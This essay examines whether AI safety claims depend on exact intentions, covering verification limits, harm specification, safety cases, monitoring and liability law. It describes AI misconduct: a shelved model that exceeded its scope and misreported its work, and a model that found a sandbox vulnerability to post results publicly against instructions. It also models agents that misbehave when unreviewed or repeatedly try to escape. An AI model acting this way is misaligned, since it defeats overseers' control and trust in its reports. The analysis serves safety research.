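In 1936, the sociologist Robert Merton published an essay on the unanticipated consequences of purposive social action. He took it for granted that people have purposes and asked why the results so often surprise them. He gave five reasons:

1. Ignorance. People don't know enough to predict the result, and it is often reasonable not to find out, since that takes time they need for other things.
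2. Error. They misjudge the situation, for instance by assuming that what worked last time will work again.
3. Immediate interest. They want the direct result so much that they don't consider any others.
4. Basic values. They feel bound to act in a certain way whatever follows. Merton's example was ascetic Protestants, whose hard work and thrift made them rich, which weakened their asceticism.
5. Predictions that change behaviour. Marx predicted that workers would grow poorer, and this encouraged them to organise, which helped to prevent it.

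An exact intention might help with the problem of immediate interest, because it would list billing among the things the developer cares about, but she would still have to think about billing when making the change. Ignorance and error would remain however precisely she specified what she wanted. For example, she may assume that a change to a date function will do no harm because the last ten didn't.

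Later writers often replaced Merton's "unanticipated" with "unintended", and the political scientist Frank de Zwart complained in 2015 that this hides the results people foresee and accept without aiming at them. If an agent knew its patch would stop the invoices and went ahead anyway, it would cause an outage that the developer didn't intend but the agent anticipated. An intended result can also be a surprise, as when the assassin who expects to miss kills his target. So a guarantee against surprises would not rule out unintended harm, or vice versa.

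### A perfectly exact standard that no program can check

Jilk asked whether a computer could check in advance that an agent will always behave well. In his model, the agent alternates between acting and receiving a perception from its environment, which produces a history of actions and perceptions. The agent's policy determines its next action from the history so far. Jilk assumes that somebody has already sorted every possible history into Good and Bad, so his standard of behaviour is exact. An agent meets the standard if, after any Good history, it picks an action that keeps the history Good whatever it perceives next.

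He then argues that no computation can decide, for every agent, whether it meets such a standard, provided that some histories are Bad and that an agent that has behaved well so far can always continue to do so. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. By this theorem, no program can decide, for every program, whether what that program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

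No program can correctly determine, for every agent, whether it meets the standard "never take down billing". Suppose such a checker existed. For any program M, we could build a coding agent that does harmless work while running M in the background, one step for each action, and takes down billing if M ever stops. This agent meets the standard exactly when M runs forever, so we could use the checker to determine whether any program M ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every M.

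Jilk calls his result unsurprising and says he mainly wanted to clarify its scope. The theorem as he states it has a gap, though. His condition requires only that, for each thing the agent might perceive next, some action would keep the history Good. But the agent must act before it perceives, so the proof needs a single action that works whatever comes next. Suppose the standard in the bank example requires the agent to guess the right date format every time. Jilk's condition holds, but no agent can be sure of meeting the standard, so a checker that always answers "no" is always correct.

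We can easily close this gap in the proof by requiring that some action be Good whatever follows, and that at least one programmable agent meet the standard. Standards that judge only the agent's actions, such as "never send the command that stops billing", satisfy this stronger condition whenever they satisfy Jilk's.

### What a proof can still establish

Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that gives the right answer about every program, but as Jilk acknowledges, it still allows proofs about particular programs. For example, it is easy to prove that an agent that never does anything will never do anything bad. A checker that may return "don't know" can also be right whenever it returns a definite answer, and developers can write programs in a restricted style that makes them easier to check. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700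 lines of C code, does what its specification requires, assuming that the compiler and hardware work correctly.

The theorem also assumes no limit on how long the agent runs. A time limit makes the question decidable, but not necessarily practical to answer. If an agent receives one of ten inputs at each of twenty steps and then stops, a computer could in principle check all 10²⁰ sequences, but at a billion sequences per second this would take more than 3,000 years.

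Jilk emphasises that a proof covers only one version of an agent, so developers must redo it after every code change. If the agent learns, the proof must also cover everything it might learn. Chip designers can prove a good deal about microprocessors because they know from the start what the chip should do, whereas people building general AI keep changing their designs.

He therefore considers proving something about a simpler component, which he calls a deontological governor. It would check each action the agent proposes and replace any that breaks the rules. For the test-passing agent, it might be a filter that blocks changes to functions used by other services. Developers could prove the filter correct once and keep it while they retrain the agent. This seems much more promising than verifying the whole agent, but the agent must be unable to tamper with the filter. If the agent can build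 other agents that don't use the same filter, developers again face the original problem of whether those agents will behave well.

Someone also has to choose the rules the filter enforces, which means working out which commands lead to bad outcomes. Jilk thinks this is the harder task. Even physics allows only limited prediction of chaotic systems, and an agent that deals with people also needs a model of how they will react. He concludes that nobody can guarantee that every outcome in the physical world will be good. He limits this conclusion to general AI and to claims of certainty, and accepts that similar methods may be useful in narrow domains.

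### Provably good intentions

Verifying outcomes is difficult, but verifying an agent's intentions instead could achieve very little, as Jilk shows with an extreme example. Suppose an agent contains a component that can output only two signals, one for choosing a good action and one for choosing a bad action. The developers build the component to always output the first signal, and they can easily prove that it does. The agent then has what Jilk calls provably good intentions. But the rest of the program determines what the agent does, and it may respond to the signal by deleting the customer database.

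The component has no intention, since an intention guides what an agent does and this signal guides nothing in particular. But Jilk also criticizes a more realistic approach, in which the component being verified does guide the system. In 2013, Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and Matt Webster proposed verifying the part of an autonomous system that makes decisions using abstract beliefs and goals, while leaving perception and movement to other parts. Jilk objects that this makes verification manageable by leaving out the hard problem. A rule such as "never kill a human" needs a definition of killing. If the definition lists methods of killing, the list will be incomplete. If it forbids causing a death, the system needs an account of causation, including who is responsible for which risks.

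A proof about decisions can still be useful if we don't mistake it for a proof about outcomes. Suppose the developers prove that the test-passing agent never runs a command that it believes will interrupt billing. If its beliefs about billing are wrong in at most 1% of jobs, and its commands do something unexpected in at most another 0.5%, it will interrupt billing in at most 1.5% of jobs. The proof rules out one cause of outages, so the developers can concentrate on measuring and reducing the others. It can't establish a limit below 1.5% without better information about those causes.

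### Whether harm can be completely specified

The argument so far has assumed that someone can write down the exact standard. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims to prove that this is impossible for harm, using information theory. Entropy, H, measures uncertainty in bits. If half of an agent's possible commands are harmful, then whether a given command is harmful has an entropy of 1 bit. Mutual information, I, measures how much of that uncertainty something else removes. Young writes O for the truth about what is harmful and I for the specification, and states the theorem as:

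I(O; I) < H(O)

If something outside a specification determines what counts as harm, the specification can never contain all the information about what is harmful. Young only sketches a proof, arguing that the truth about harm is external to the specification and so contains information the specification lacks, which means the specification is not perfect.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a specification can fully capture something external to it. Suppose a company decides which of its services an agent must never interrupt, and the developer copies the list into the agent's instructions. The list is external because the company determines it, but the copy is complete. Young's proof assumes that anything external contains extra information, which is what it was supposed to show. The theorem also fails when nothing is harmful, since both sides of the inequality are then zero. Elsewhere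 in the paper, Young replaces "less than" with "less than or equal to", but this weaker inequality holds for any two variables, so it rules nothing out.

Young also proposes measuring how well a system is aligned by dividing the mutual information by the entropy, and treats higher ratios as safer. The table gives the ratio for three specifications when half of all commands are harmful, as before.

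| How the specification classifies commands | Correct | Information about harm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every command correctly | 100% | 1 bit | 1 |
| One in ten wrongly, at random | 90% | 0.53 bits | 0.53 |
| Every harmful command as safe and every safe one as harmful | 0% | 1 bit | 1 |

Mutual information measures how well we could work out the truth from a specification. A specification that gets everything backwards therefore scores as well as a perfect one, and much better than one that is usually right, because we could recover the truth by reversing every answer. Inferring goals from behaviour has the same problem when it can't distinguish a goal from its opposite.

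Young has a better argument, based on disagreement about the word "harm". In one example, a hospital can treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries, and people disagree about which choice does less harm. No specification can match everyone's use of the word. But the problem is that what is to be specified is inexact, as with a vague instruction, and an exact intention would by definition not have this problem. The argument gives a reason to doubt that anyone has an exact intention about harm, but it doesn't show that someone who had one couldn't write it down.

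### Whether unintended consequences are inevitable

Forrest Landry, a philosopher, and Remmelt Ellen, who organises research on the limits of control, make the much stronger claim that general AI will inevitably have unintended consequences, which will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for people. Ellen's *Fundamental Controllability Limits* describes a research field that would check the premises and logic of such arguments.

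In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 183*, a 2023 podcast, Landry defends part of the argument. He says that to keep an AI system safe, people must know its inputs, model how it works, predict its outputs, judge whether they are safe, and block those that aren't. He thinks Rice's theorem and results in control theory prevent people from doing any of these things well enough. In his view, we can't establish in general that a system will be even 10% aligned over the next ten minutes.

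This overstates Rice's theorem, which doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular agent always follows a particular rule. Rutt, the host, objects that engineers can't guarantee that a bridge will never fall down either, but they can make it safe enough to use. Landry replies that engineers have reliable models of bridges but not of AI. He adds that AI systems can change the conditions they operate in, for instance when one model's outputs become training data for the next. These objections are better than the appeal to Rice, but they depend on how well people understand AI systems and could become less true as people learn more.

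The larger argument is called substrate-needs convergence. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* starts from the limits on how well any system can sense, model and act on its surroundings. It concludes that a superintelligent AI that repairs and upgrades itself will produce effects that even it can't foresee. Some of its new parts will happen to act in ways that help them persist and spread, and these parts will become more common over time, much as successful organisms do. Because machines work well in conditions that people can't survive, the system will gradually change the environment in ways that kill us.

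The argument begins with an AI that acts in line with the goals people gave it, and its conclusion is that the AI will become dangerous anyway. None of these premises is about defining intentions, so if the argument works, it applies equally to exact and vague intentions. Someone who cites it as evidence that intentions can't be specified has misunderstood it.

Critics most often reject the premise that keeping the system's parts directed at its original goals takes more control than any system could have. The post leaves the proof of this premise to other work. *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, a plan for a project led by Ellen, states that nobody has yet proved mathematically that such an AI can't be contained. In the comments on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, one critic accepts that some errors are almost inevitable but denies that small errors must build up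 to disaster. The critic argues that people already run complicated systems with very low failure rates, and that a more intelligent system could spend more of its effort on backups and corrections.

Defenders reply that safeguards fail in places nobody thought to check. They cite the Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight even though the company and its regulator had procedures that should have prevented it. They also argue that an AI that keeps changing itself is harder to protect than an aircraft, whose design stays fixed. This is a reasonable argument for expecting failures, but one lost door doesn't show that failures must accumulate until the whole system is out of control.

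Whether disaster is inevitable depends partly on how the risk changes over time. If the chance of losing control is 0.1% every year, the chance of losing it within 1,000 years is about 63%, and it approaches 100% as the system keeps running. But if the yearly risk starts at 0.1% and halves each year, the total risk never exceeds 0.2%. Proving that disaster is inevitable therefore requires showing that the pressure on safeguards outpaces improvements to them, not just that every safeguard is imperfect. Evolutionary pressure might outpace those improvements, but nobody has shown that it must.

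Another commenter compares the AI to a villager who learns that he will turn into a werewolf and kill everyone he loves. A villager who cared about the others would prevent this, even if he had to die to do it, and an aligned AI that understood the argument would presumably shut itself down. A defender answers that the AI might conclude that alignment is impossible and pursue some other goal. But the defender is then no longer assuming that the AI was aligned.

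Some people who are very pessimistic about AI also reject the impossibility claim. *AGI Ruin*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that people are likely to fail to build a superintelligence that leaves anyone alive. But it denies that building one is impossible in principle, and suggests that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

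### When serving an intention changes it

An agent that always produces what its principal intends could still do harm by changing those intentions. The people and machines around us help form our intentions, but Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that most work on AI safety treats them as if nothing outside a person influenced them. An AI that tries to fulfil our intentions may find it easiest to change them into ones that are easier to fulfil, and it can do this without deceiving anyone or seeking power.

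Suppose the test-passing agent is better at quick patches than at thorough repairs, and it tends to recommend what it does well. After a year, the developer has come to prefer quick patches. Every month, the agent has done exactly what she intended that month. The state of her code is an unintended consequence if judged by her original intention, but not if judged by her current one. Both intentions may be exact, but that doesn't determine which one should count.

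Mitelut and colleagues also ran simulations in which AI systems recommended actions to simplified people. They report that systems able to affect people's values could change those values drastically, even when the systems' influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. This shows that small, repeated pressures can add up, but it is weak evidence about how much real people would change, since real people argue with advice, stop taking it and hear from others who disagree.

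Mitelut and colleagues propose that AI systems should preserve human agency as a separate goal, not merely as part of what people intend. They insist on this while anticipating the objection that a complete intention would already cover it, since a developer could intend to keep her own judgment. There is good reason for a separate goal, at least in practice, because someone will complain when an agent breaks billing, but a developer whose preferences have shifted may have no complaint, so checking the results against what she now wants won't reveal the problem.

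### Proof relative to a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes combining three components to obtain guarantees about outcomes despite these difficulties. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may show that a harm can't happen in the model, or only that its probability is below some limit.

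For the test-passing agent, the world model could be a map of which services use which functions, and the specification could require that billing keep sending invoices. The verifier would reject the rewritten date function if the map showed that billing uses it. If the map left this out, the verifier would correctly prove that the patch was safe in the model, but the invoices would still stop. For the same reason, a proof that the risk is below one in a million gives little assurance if one map in a hundred leaves out something important.

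Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the guarantee is only as good as the world model. Andrew Dickson, a critic of the approach, argued in 2024 that we can't expect models good enough for strong guarantees about complicated parts of the physical world, such as human bodies, because we lack the theories and the detailed measurements. He did not object to proofs about software. Supporters can answer that a model doesn't have to be accurate in every detail, as long as it errs on the side of caution. For example, if we don't know whether a service uses a function, we can mark it on the map as using it. This works well when there is a finite list of services to be cautious about, but less well for an AI that advises the public, because almost any advice could harm somebody and a sufficiently cautious model would rule out all of it.

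ARIA, a British government research agency, has funded work in this direction through a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed. Researchers have made clear progress on the verifier's part of the job. In 2025, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave language models more than 12,000 formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs that they met them. The models succeeded on 82% of the specifications in the programming language Dafny, 44% of those for Rust and 27% of those in Lean. Newer models probably do better. Making proofs easier to produce would also weaken Jilk's complaint that developers have to redo them after every change. But the researchers supplied the specifications, so the results don't show whether a language model could write a specification that matched what a developer wanted, or build a reliable model of the world outside the program.

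### Excluding everything, excluding a list, or limiting the odds

"No unintended consequences" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about whether it is achievable often have different ones in mind.

| Claim about the test-passing agent | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Its patches never have any unintended consequence | An action that fits the intention in every possible state of the world |
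| Its patches never change the output of an existing function | A proof about each patch, or a filter that blocks such changes |
| Its patches cause outages in fewer than one job in 100,000 | A record of many similar jobs |

Haider argues in *The Impossibility of AI Containment* that complete control of advanced AI is unattainable, where complete control means that people can fully predict what an AI will do and that it satisfies every safety requirement. This is plausible for any agent that acts in an open environment, but people also lack complete control of most things they use, including bridges. They may still be able to reliably exclude a particular kind of harm. For example, a bank can prevent an agent from transferring money by never giving it access to the accounts, even if the bank can't predict anything else the agent will do.

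The weakness of excluding a list of harms is that somebody has to write the list. Even if the developer had listed "billing stops" as a harm, she or the agent would still have needed to know what could cause it. Listing forbidden actions is often easier. A rule against changing the output of existing functions would have prevented the outage even if nobody knew that billing used the date function. But it would not prevent a new function from using up the server's memory and stopping billing that way.

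We can put an upper limit on the probability without a complete list or a complete model. Rutt suggested sending an AI system a million test inputs and studying the outputs. If a million randomly chosen jobs caused no outages, we could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about three in a million. This assumes that future jobs resemble the tested ones, and Landry's point that AI systems change their own surroundings is a good reason to doubt that they always will. It also assumes that testing would reveal the harm, but a trial that ends when the eleven tests pass would miss an outage that begins at midnight.

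*Bounded Alignment* (2025) argues that we should expect only this kind of assurance from AI agents with general intelligence, and proposes that their behaviour should be acceptable almost always, to almost everyone it affects. How reassuring this is depends on how common and how bad the exceptions are. An agent that behaves acceptably in 99.99% of jobs and does a million jobs a day will behave unacceptably 100 times a day. The company may not mind 100 badly formatted dates, but it would mind very much if one failure deleted all its customer records. It could reasonably accept a low probability of formatting errors but insist on ruling out the loss of its records, for instance by keeping backups that the agent can't reach.

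None of these measures requires anyone to specify an intention exactly. Whoever wrote the rule against changing existing functions might know nothing about this developer, her tests or her release plans. But the rule would also block many repairs she wanted, and someone who knew more about her intentions could write a less restrictive one.

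## Which safety claims depend on intention

Suppose the company that sells the test-passing agent wants to assure customers that the agent is safe. It could make at least five different claims:

1. The agent has no harmful aims.
2. The agent does what its principal intends.
3. The agent has no unintended consequences.
4. The agent stays within a list of permissions.
5. The probability of a stated harm is below a stated bound.

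The billing outage doesn't show that the agent had a harmful aim, since the agent was trying to fix the tests. Whether the outage counts as an unintended consequence depends on whether the developer's intention covered billing. The agent exceeded its permissions only if the list ruled out changes to shared functions. One outage in a million jobs is consistent with a bound of one in 100,000.

| Claim | Whose intention it mentions | How exact the intention must be | What would refute the claim |
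|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful aims | The system's | Clear enough to exclude harmful aims | Evidence that the system seeks a harm as an end or a means |
| Does what its principal intends | The principal's, and the system's if trying is enough | Clear enough for the task | A case where the system understood the request and pursued something else |
| No unintended consequences | That of a named party, such as the user | It must settle every result | One result that conflicts with the intention |
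| Stays within listed permissions | Nobody's, once the list exists | The list must be exact instead | One action outside the list |
| Harm is rarer than a bound | Nobody's | The harm must be defined instead | The harm happening clearly more often than the bound allows |

One safety claim is that an agent does what its principal intends. Christiano's weaker version requires only that the agent try to do so. If the agent tries to make a repair its principal wants and fails, the failure counts against the stronger claim but not the weaker one. Only the claim about unintended consequences requires an intention that determines, for every consequence, whether it was intended.

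### Ruling out harmful aims

We can sometimes rule out harmful aims without knowing what a system's aims are. An investigator may be unable to tell whether the test-passing agent wants sound code or a favourable report from the test runner. But if every reasonable interpretation excludes wanting to sabotage the company, she can say that the agent doesn't want to. Wanting a favourable report is harder to classify, because it is harmless when repairing the code is the easiest way to get one and harmful when disabling the tests is easier.

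Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on its model Claude Opus 4.6 makes a claim that depends on intention, that the model has "no dangerous coherent misaligned goals". The adjectives make this claim much narrower. It doesn't cover erratic failures, because they aren't coherent, and the same heading allows for "limited context-dependent misalignment", which could include a bad persona that appears only in some conversations. Anthropic bases the claim on its experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and tests before release. It adds that the model could not have undermined those tests, in part because it was unreliable at complex tasks, an argument that will weaken as models become more reliable.

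Developers also publish system cards, which describe a new model and the tests they ran on it. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic writes that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties" compared with Claude Fable 5, which it had assessed as posing "very low alignment risk". The first phrase is about the model's tendencies, while the second resembles a claim about the probability of harm. But the second phrase itself includes neither a number nor a particular harm, so it is hard to say how many incidents would refute it. If Anthropic was wrong about Fable 5, the comparison gives little assurance about Opus 5.

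*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises three concerns about the safety evidence for an earlier model. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning miss any reasoning it doesn't write down. Anthropic may have underestimated how often the model recognised that it was being tested. And the models that graded its behaviour were mostly from its own family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The post concludes that some of the verdicts are too confident, not that the model is unsafe. These problems are worst for claims about aims, because an investigator can check a claim about actions, such as whether an agent used a forbidden tool, against a log, whatever the agent wrote or suspected at the time.

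### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", or in how it told users about the work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

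The second problem was reported as deception. Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as requiring an aim, and it is hard to show that a model had one. But OpenAI didn't need to show that, because anybody with the logs could check that the model gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done in some tests. A customer who relies on a coding agent's reports has good reason to reject an agent whose reports are often wrong, whether or not it intends to deceive.

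The problem of scope is harder to classify. If a user has listed what an agent may do, going beyond the list breaches its permissions. But users rarely write such lists, and without one, whether the agent has exceeded its authority depends on what the user intended. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that the new model was better at avoiding "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished, and that Jain said it was difficult to balance this against staying in scope. Suppose the test-passing agent can't finish without a software library that nobody has told it to install. The developer may call it lazy if it stops, or say it should have asked if it installs the library, and her instruction to make the tests pass doesn't settle which complaint would be right.

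So OpenAI rejected a model for failing to do what people intended, without having an exact account of what they intended. This is reasonable if the failures were clear, such as using an obviously unsafe outside service. A decision based mostly on cases like the missing library would be harder to defend.

### What a safety case has to show

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk. Neither definition mentions intention, so the main claim of a safety case is closest to a bound on the probability of harm, though somebody still has to decide what risk is acceptable.

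However, the arguments for that claim may rely on intention. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star" because rigorous arguments are harder to make about AI than about aviation or nuclear power.

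The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* divides OpenAI's guidelines into alignment training, containment and monitoring. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models. For alignment, developers should avoid rewarding models that exploit flaws in their tasks. This depends on the developers' intentions, because something is a flaw only if it rewards behavior they didn't want. For containment, developers should attack their own sandboxes, the closed environments in which models train, and fix any gaps. This requires much less interpretation, because developers can check whether a model has reached the internet without deciding what they wanted it to do. Monitoring falls between the two, because a live monitor that pauses a run when it detects a misaligned action needs some standard for what counts as misaligned.

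The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, called the guidelines a good list but wanted a misalignment incident to count as soon as the model intends or attempts it, even if something prevents it or the model strategically gives up. There is a good case for counting attempts, because a blocked attempt to leave a sandbox, though harmless, is strong evidence of what the model may do elsewhere and will usually appear in a log. An intention that never leads to an attempt may appear only in the model's written reasoning, if at all. OpenAI advises developers not to let automated graders see that reasoning during training, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring.

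Newer documents rely less on intention where developers know least about it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so the company trains frontier models without live internet access. It depends mostly on sandboxes and monitoring during training, and more on alignment once models have wider access. This order makes sense, because a company can cut a training run off from the internet, but a customer's coding agent is useless unless it can change the customer's code. As a system is allowed to do more, a list of permissions protects people less, and the safety case depends more on what the system will try to do.

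According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI's leaders warned on 30 November that a system designed to follow human intentions could still be difficult to control if it far exceeded human understanding. They proposed that developers show they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour before building more powerful ones. A developer could meet this condition without specifying what the model intends, as long as the monitor reliably detects the behaviour that matters.

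### How the law replaces intention

Courts and legislators often have to decide cases where nobody can establish what someone intended, and one solution is to rely on a written record. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, as specified in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If the company sold the test-passing agent as a tool for repairing software, that is its intended purpose, whatever its managers privately hoped it would be used for. This definition fixes the intention before anything goes wrong, as Großmann wanted, but it is only as exact as the documents, and "repairing software" could cover almost anything a programmer does.

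The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Both definitions concern how people use a system, not what it aims at. The developer used the agent as its provider intended, so the outage involved no misuse. A coding agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk under the Act. Providers of systems that do must consider risks from both intended use and foreseeable misuse, so they can't dismiss a harm just because nobody intended it.

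Whether a harm is foreseeable depends on how specifically we describe it. Anyone who works with coding agents could foresee that a patch will sometimes break another service, even though hardly anyone could have foreseen that this patch would stop the invoices. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) questions whether a requirement of foreseeability suits AI agents, because they are unpredictable and people can see little of what they do. If liability required the exact harm to be foreseeable, the least predictable agents would create the least liability, which seems perverse.

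Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose a more general solution in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They argue that AI programs, at least current ones, don't have intentions the way humans do. If liability requires intention, companies could avoid it by using programs in place of people. So they want the law to presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. They would hold the people who designed, maintained and used the program responsible, rather than the program itself. Where liability now depends on a person's purpose or knowledge, it would depend instead on whether those people took reasonable care.

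One of Ayres and Balkin's examples is a language model whose output attributes made-up crimes to a real person. In American law, a public figure who sues for defamation has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask this about a language model. They would treat the model as a defectively designed product and ask whether its designers chose the training material carefully, tested the model and filtered its output. A person who publishes the model's output has intentions, so the ordinary rules still apply to that person, with an added duty to check.

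Ayres and Balkin also explain that the law considers people's actual states of mind because someone who fears punishment for an innocent mistake may keep quiet. In 2023, the US Supreme Court held in *Counterman v. Colorado* that prosecutors in a threats case must show that the defendant had some understanding that his statements were threatening. Programs, they argue, have no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence. This argument would still have some force if later systems had intentions, because having intentions doesn't by itself give a system a right to speak.

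Objective standards can still depend partly on someone's state of mind. Ashton points out that under the Model Penal Code, an influential American model for criminal law, a person is reckless only if he is aware of a risk, while an outside standard determines whether the risk was acceptable. Ayres and Balkin would drop the awareness requirement for programs. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) would instead keep a place for artificial intentions, without making AI systems legal persons. It proposes factors for deciding when AI conduct counts as intentional for a specific legal purpose, drawing on experiments in which agents persisted in a goal or formed strategies. An agent's conduct might then be intentional for one purpose and not for another. This could work well in court, but it gives up the idea that there is one definite answer to what the agent intended.

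### Accidents and plans

The obvious objection to leaving intention out of a safety claim is that this treats accidental harm the same as planned harm. The difference may not matter for compensation, since the invoices are late either way, but it matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to keep using the agent.

Suppose two coding agents each break a service in one job out of 10,000 during testing. The first is occasionally careless. The second breaks a service whenever nobody will review the job, because that is quicker, and during testing the reviewers skipped only one job in 10,000. A company then uses both agents and reviews half of each agent's jobs. The careless agent still breaks a service in one job out of 10,000, but the other now breaks a service in half of its jobs. Both agents had met the same bound in testing, so the company would have needed to know their aims to tell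 which one to avoid.

An agent's aims also affect how much protection several safeguards provide together. Suppose an agent tries to leave its sandbox in one job in 1,000, the sandbox fails to stop one attempt in 100, and a monitor misses one escape in ten. If these failures are independent, an undetected escape happens in one job in a million. That might be a fair estimate for an agent that runs into the sandbox's limits by accident. But an agent that wants to get out will keep trying. With 100 independent attempts, its chance of getting out rises from 1% to about 63%, and it may learn something from each failure.

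OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case of this kind. The company had told a model to post its results only to Slack, but the model followed the benchmark's instructions, which called for a public submission on GitHub. Its sandbox blocked external access, so the model spent an hour finding a vulnerability and then made the submission. The sandbox had been strong enough for earlier models because they gave up when it blocked them.

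We don't need to know the model's exact intention to see the danger. It may have wanted to complete the benchmark, to follow what it took to be the governing instruction, or to get credit for the result, and any of these would lead it to look for a way out. To predict the model's behaviour, we need to know whether it depends on something that will change, such as whether anyone is checking. An experimenter can test this by changing that condition. It is hard to know which conditions to vary, but a good guess about the agent's aims helps.

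In its work on monitoring, OpenAI similarly concluded that each of an agent's actions may look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would have approved, so it built a monitor to follow entire runs. It wants monitors to answer the question "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" That question is about aims, but a rough answer is often enough to pause the run and alert a person. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. Because the model had already misbehaved in these situations, the replays are better evidence that the monitor recognises known problems than that it will recognise new ones.

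### Vague permissions and vague harms

Replacing intentions with permissions or lists of harms doesn't remove vagueness, because their terms can be vague too. A rule that lets an agent edit files only in one folder leaves little doubt about what is allowed, but a rule against using outside services "without good reason" is as vague as the original instruction. Clear rules don't ensure compliance either, since the instruction to post only to Slack was clear and the agent still broke it.

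OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. It isn't clear whether 1,500 deaths are "thousands", or which injuries are grave. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* takes its risk categories from the EU AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The California law sets a lower threshold for a catastrophe, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. An AI-assisted attack that killed 500 people could therefore be catastrophic under the California law but not severe under the *Preparedness Framework*. So a company and a critic can mean different things by "the risk is low" without either being wrong about the facts.

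A vague definition of a harm is easier to deal with than a vague intention, because people can agree on a cutoff beforehand without finding out what anyone intended. Often they don't need a cutoff. Suppose the company promises fewer than one outage in 10,000 jobs, or at most 99 in a million. In a million jobs, it records 40 clear outages and 30 slowdowns that might count. The total is between 40 and 70, so the company has kept its promise on any reasonable definition of an outage. With 80 slowdowns, the total could be as high as 120, and the company and its customers would have to decide what counts.

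Some rules still depend on intention. *Law-Following AI* (2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws, so that they don't do things that would be illegal if a human did them. But many crimes are defined partly by a state of mind. For example, someone who takes a laptop believing it is hers hasn't stolen it. To decide whether an agent that copied a customer's files did something that would be theft if a person did it, we would have to establish what the agent believed and intended, or use a substitute such as Ayres and Balkin's presumption.

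Rules about single agents can also miss harms that no single agent causes. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that billions of agents could each make rapid decisions that are harmless individually but destructive together, while all of them obey the law. For example, if a thousand agents each add a small, permitted load to the same server, it may fail even though none of them meant any harm. A bound on how often the server fails would cover this case, but someone has to measure failures for the whole system.

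An approximate intention is enough for many practical purposes, as long as every reasonable version of it classifies the cases that come up in the same way. How often borderline cases come up depends on the agent. Suppose a developer asks for small patches. If the agent usually changes three lines, she doesn't need to decide whether 80 lines is small. But if the agent earns more reward for larger patches and loses reward only when she objects, many of its patches will be about as large as she will tolerate, and she will need to set a maximum number of lines.
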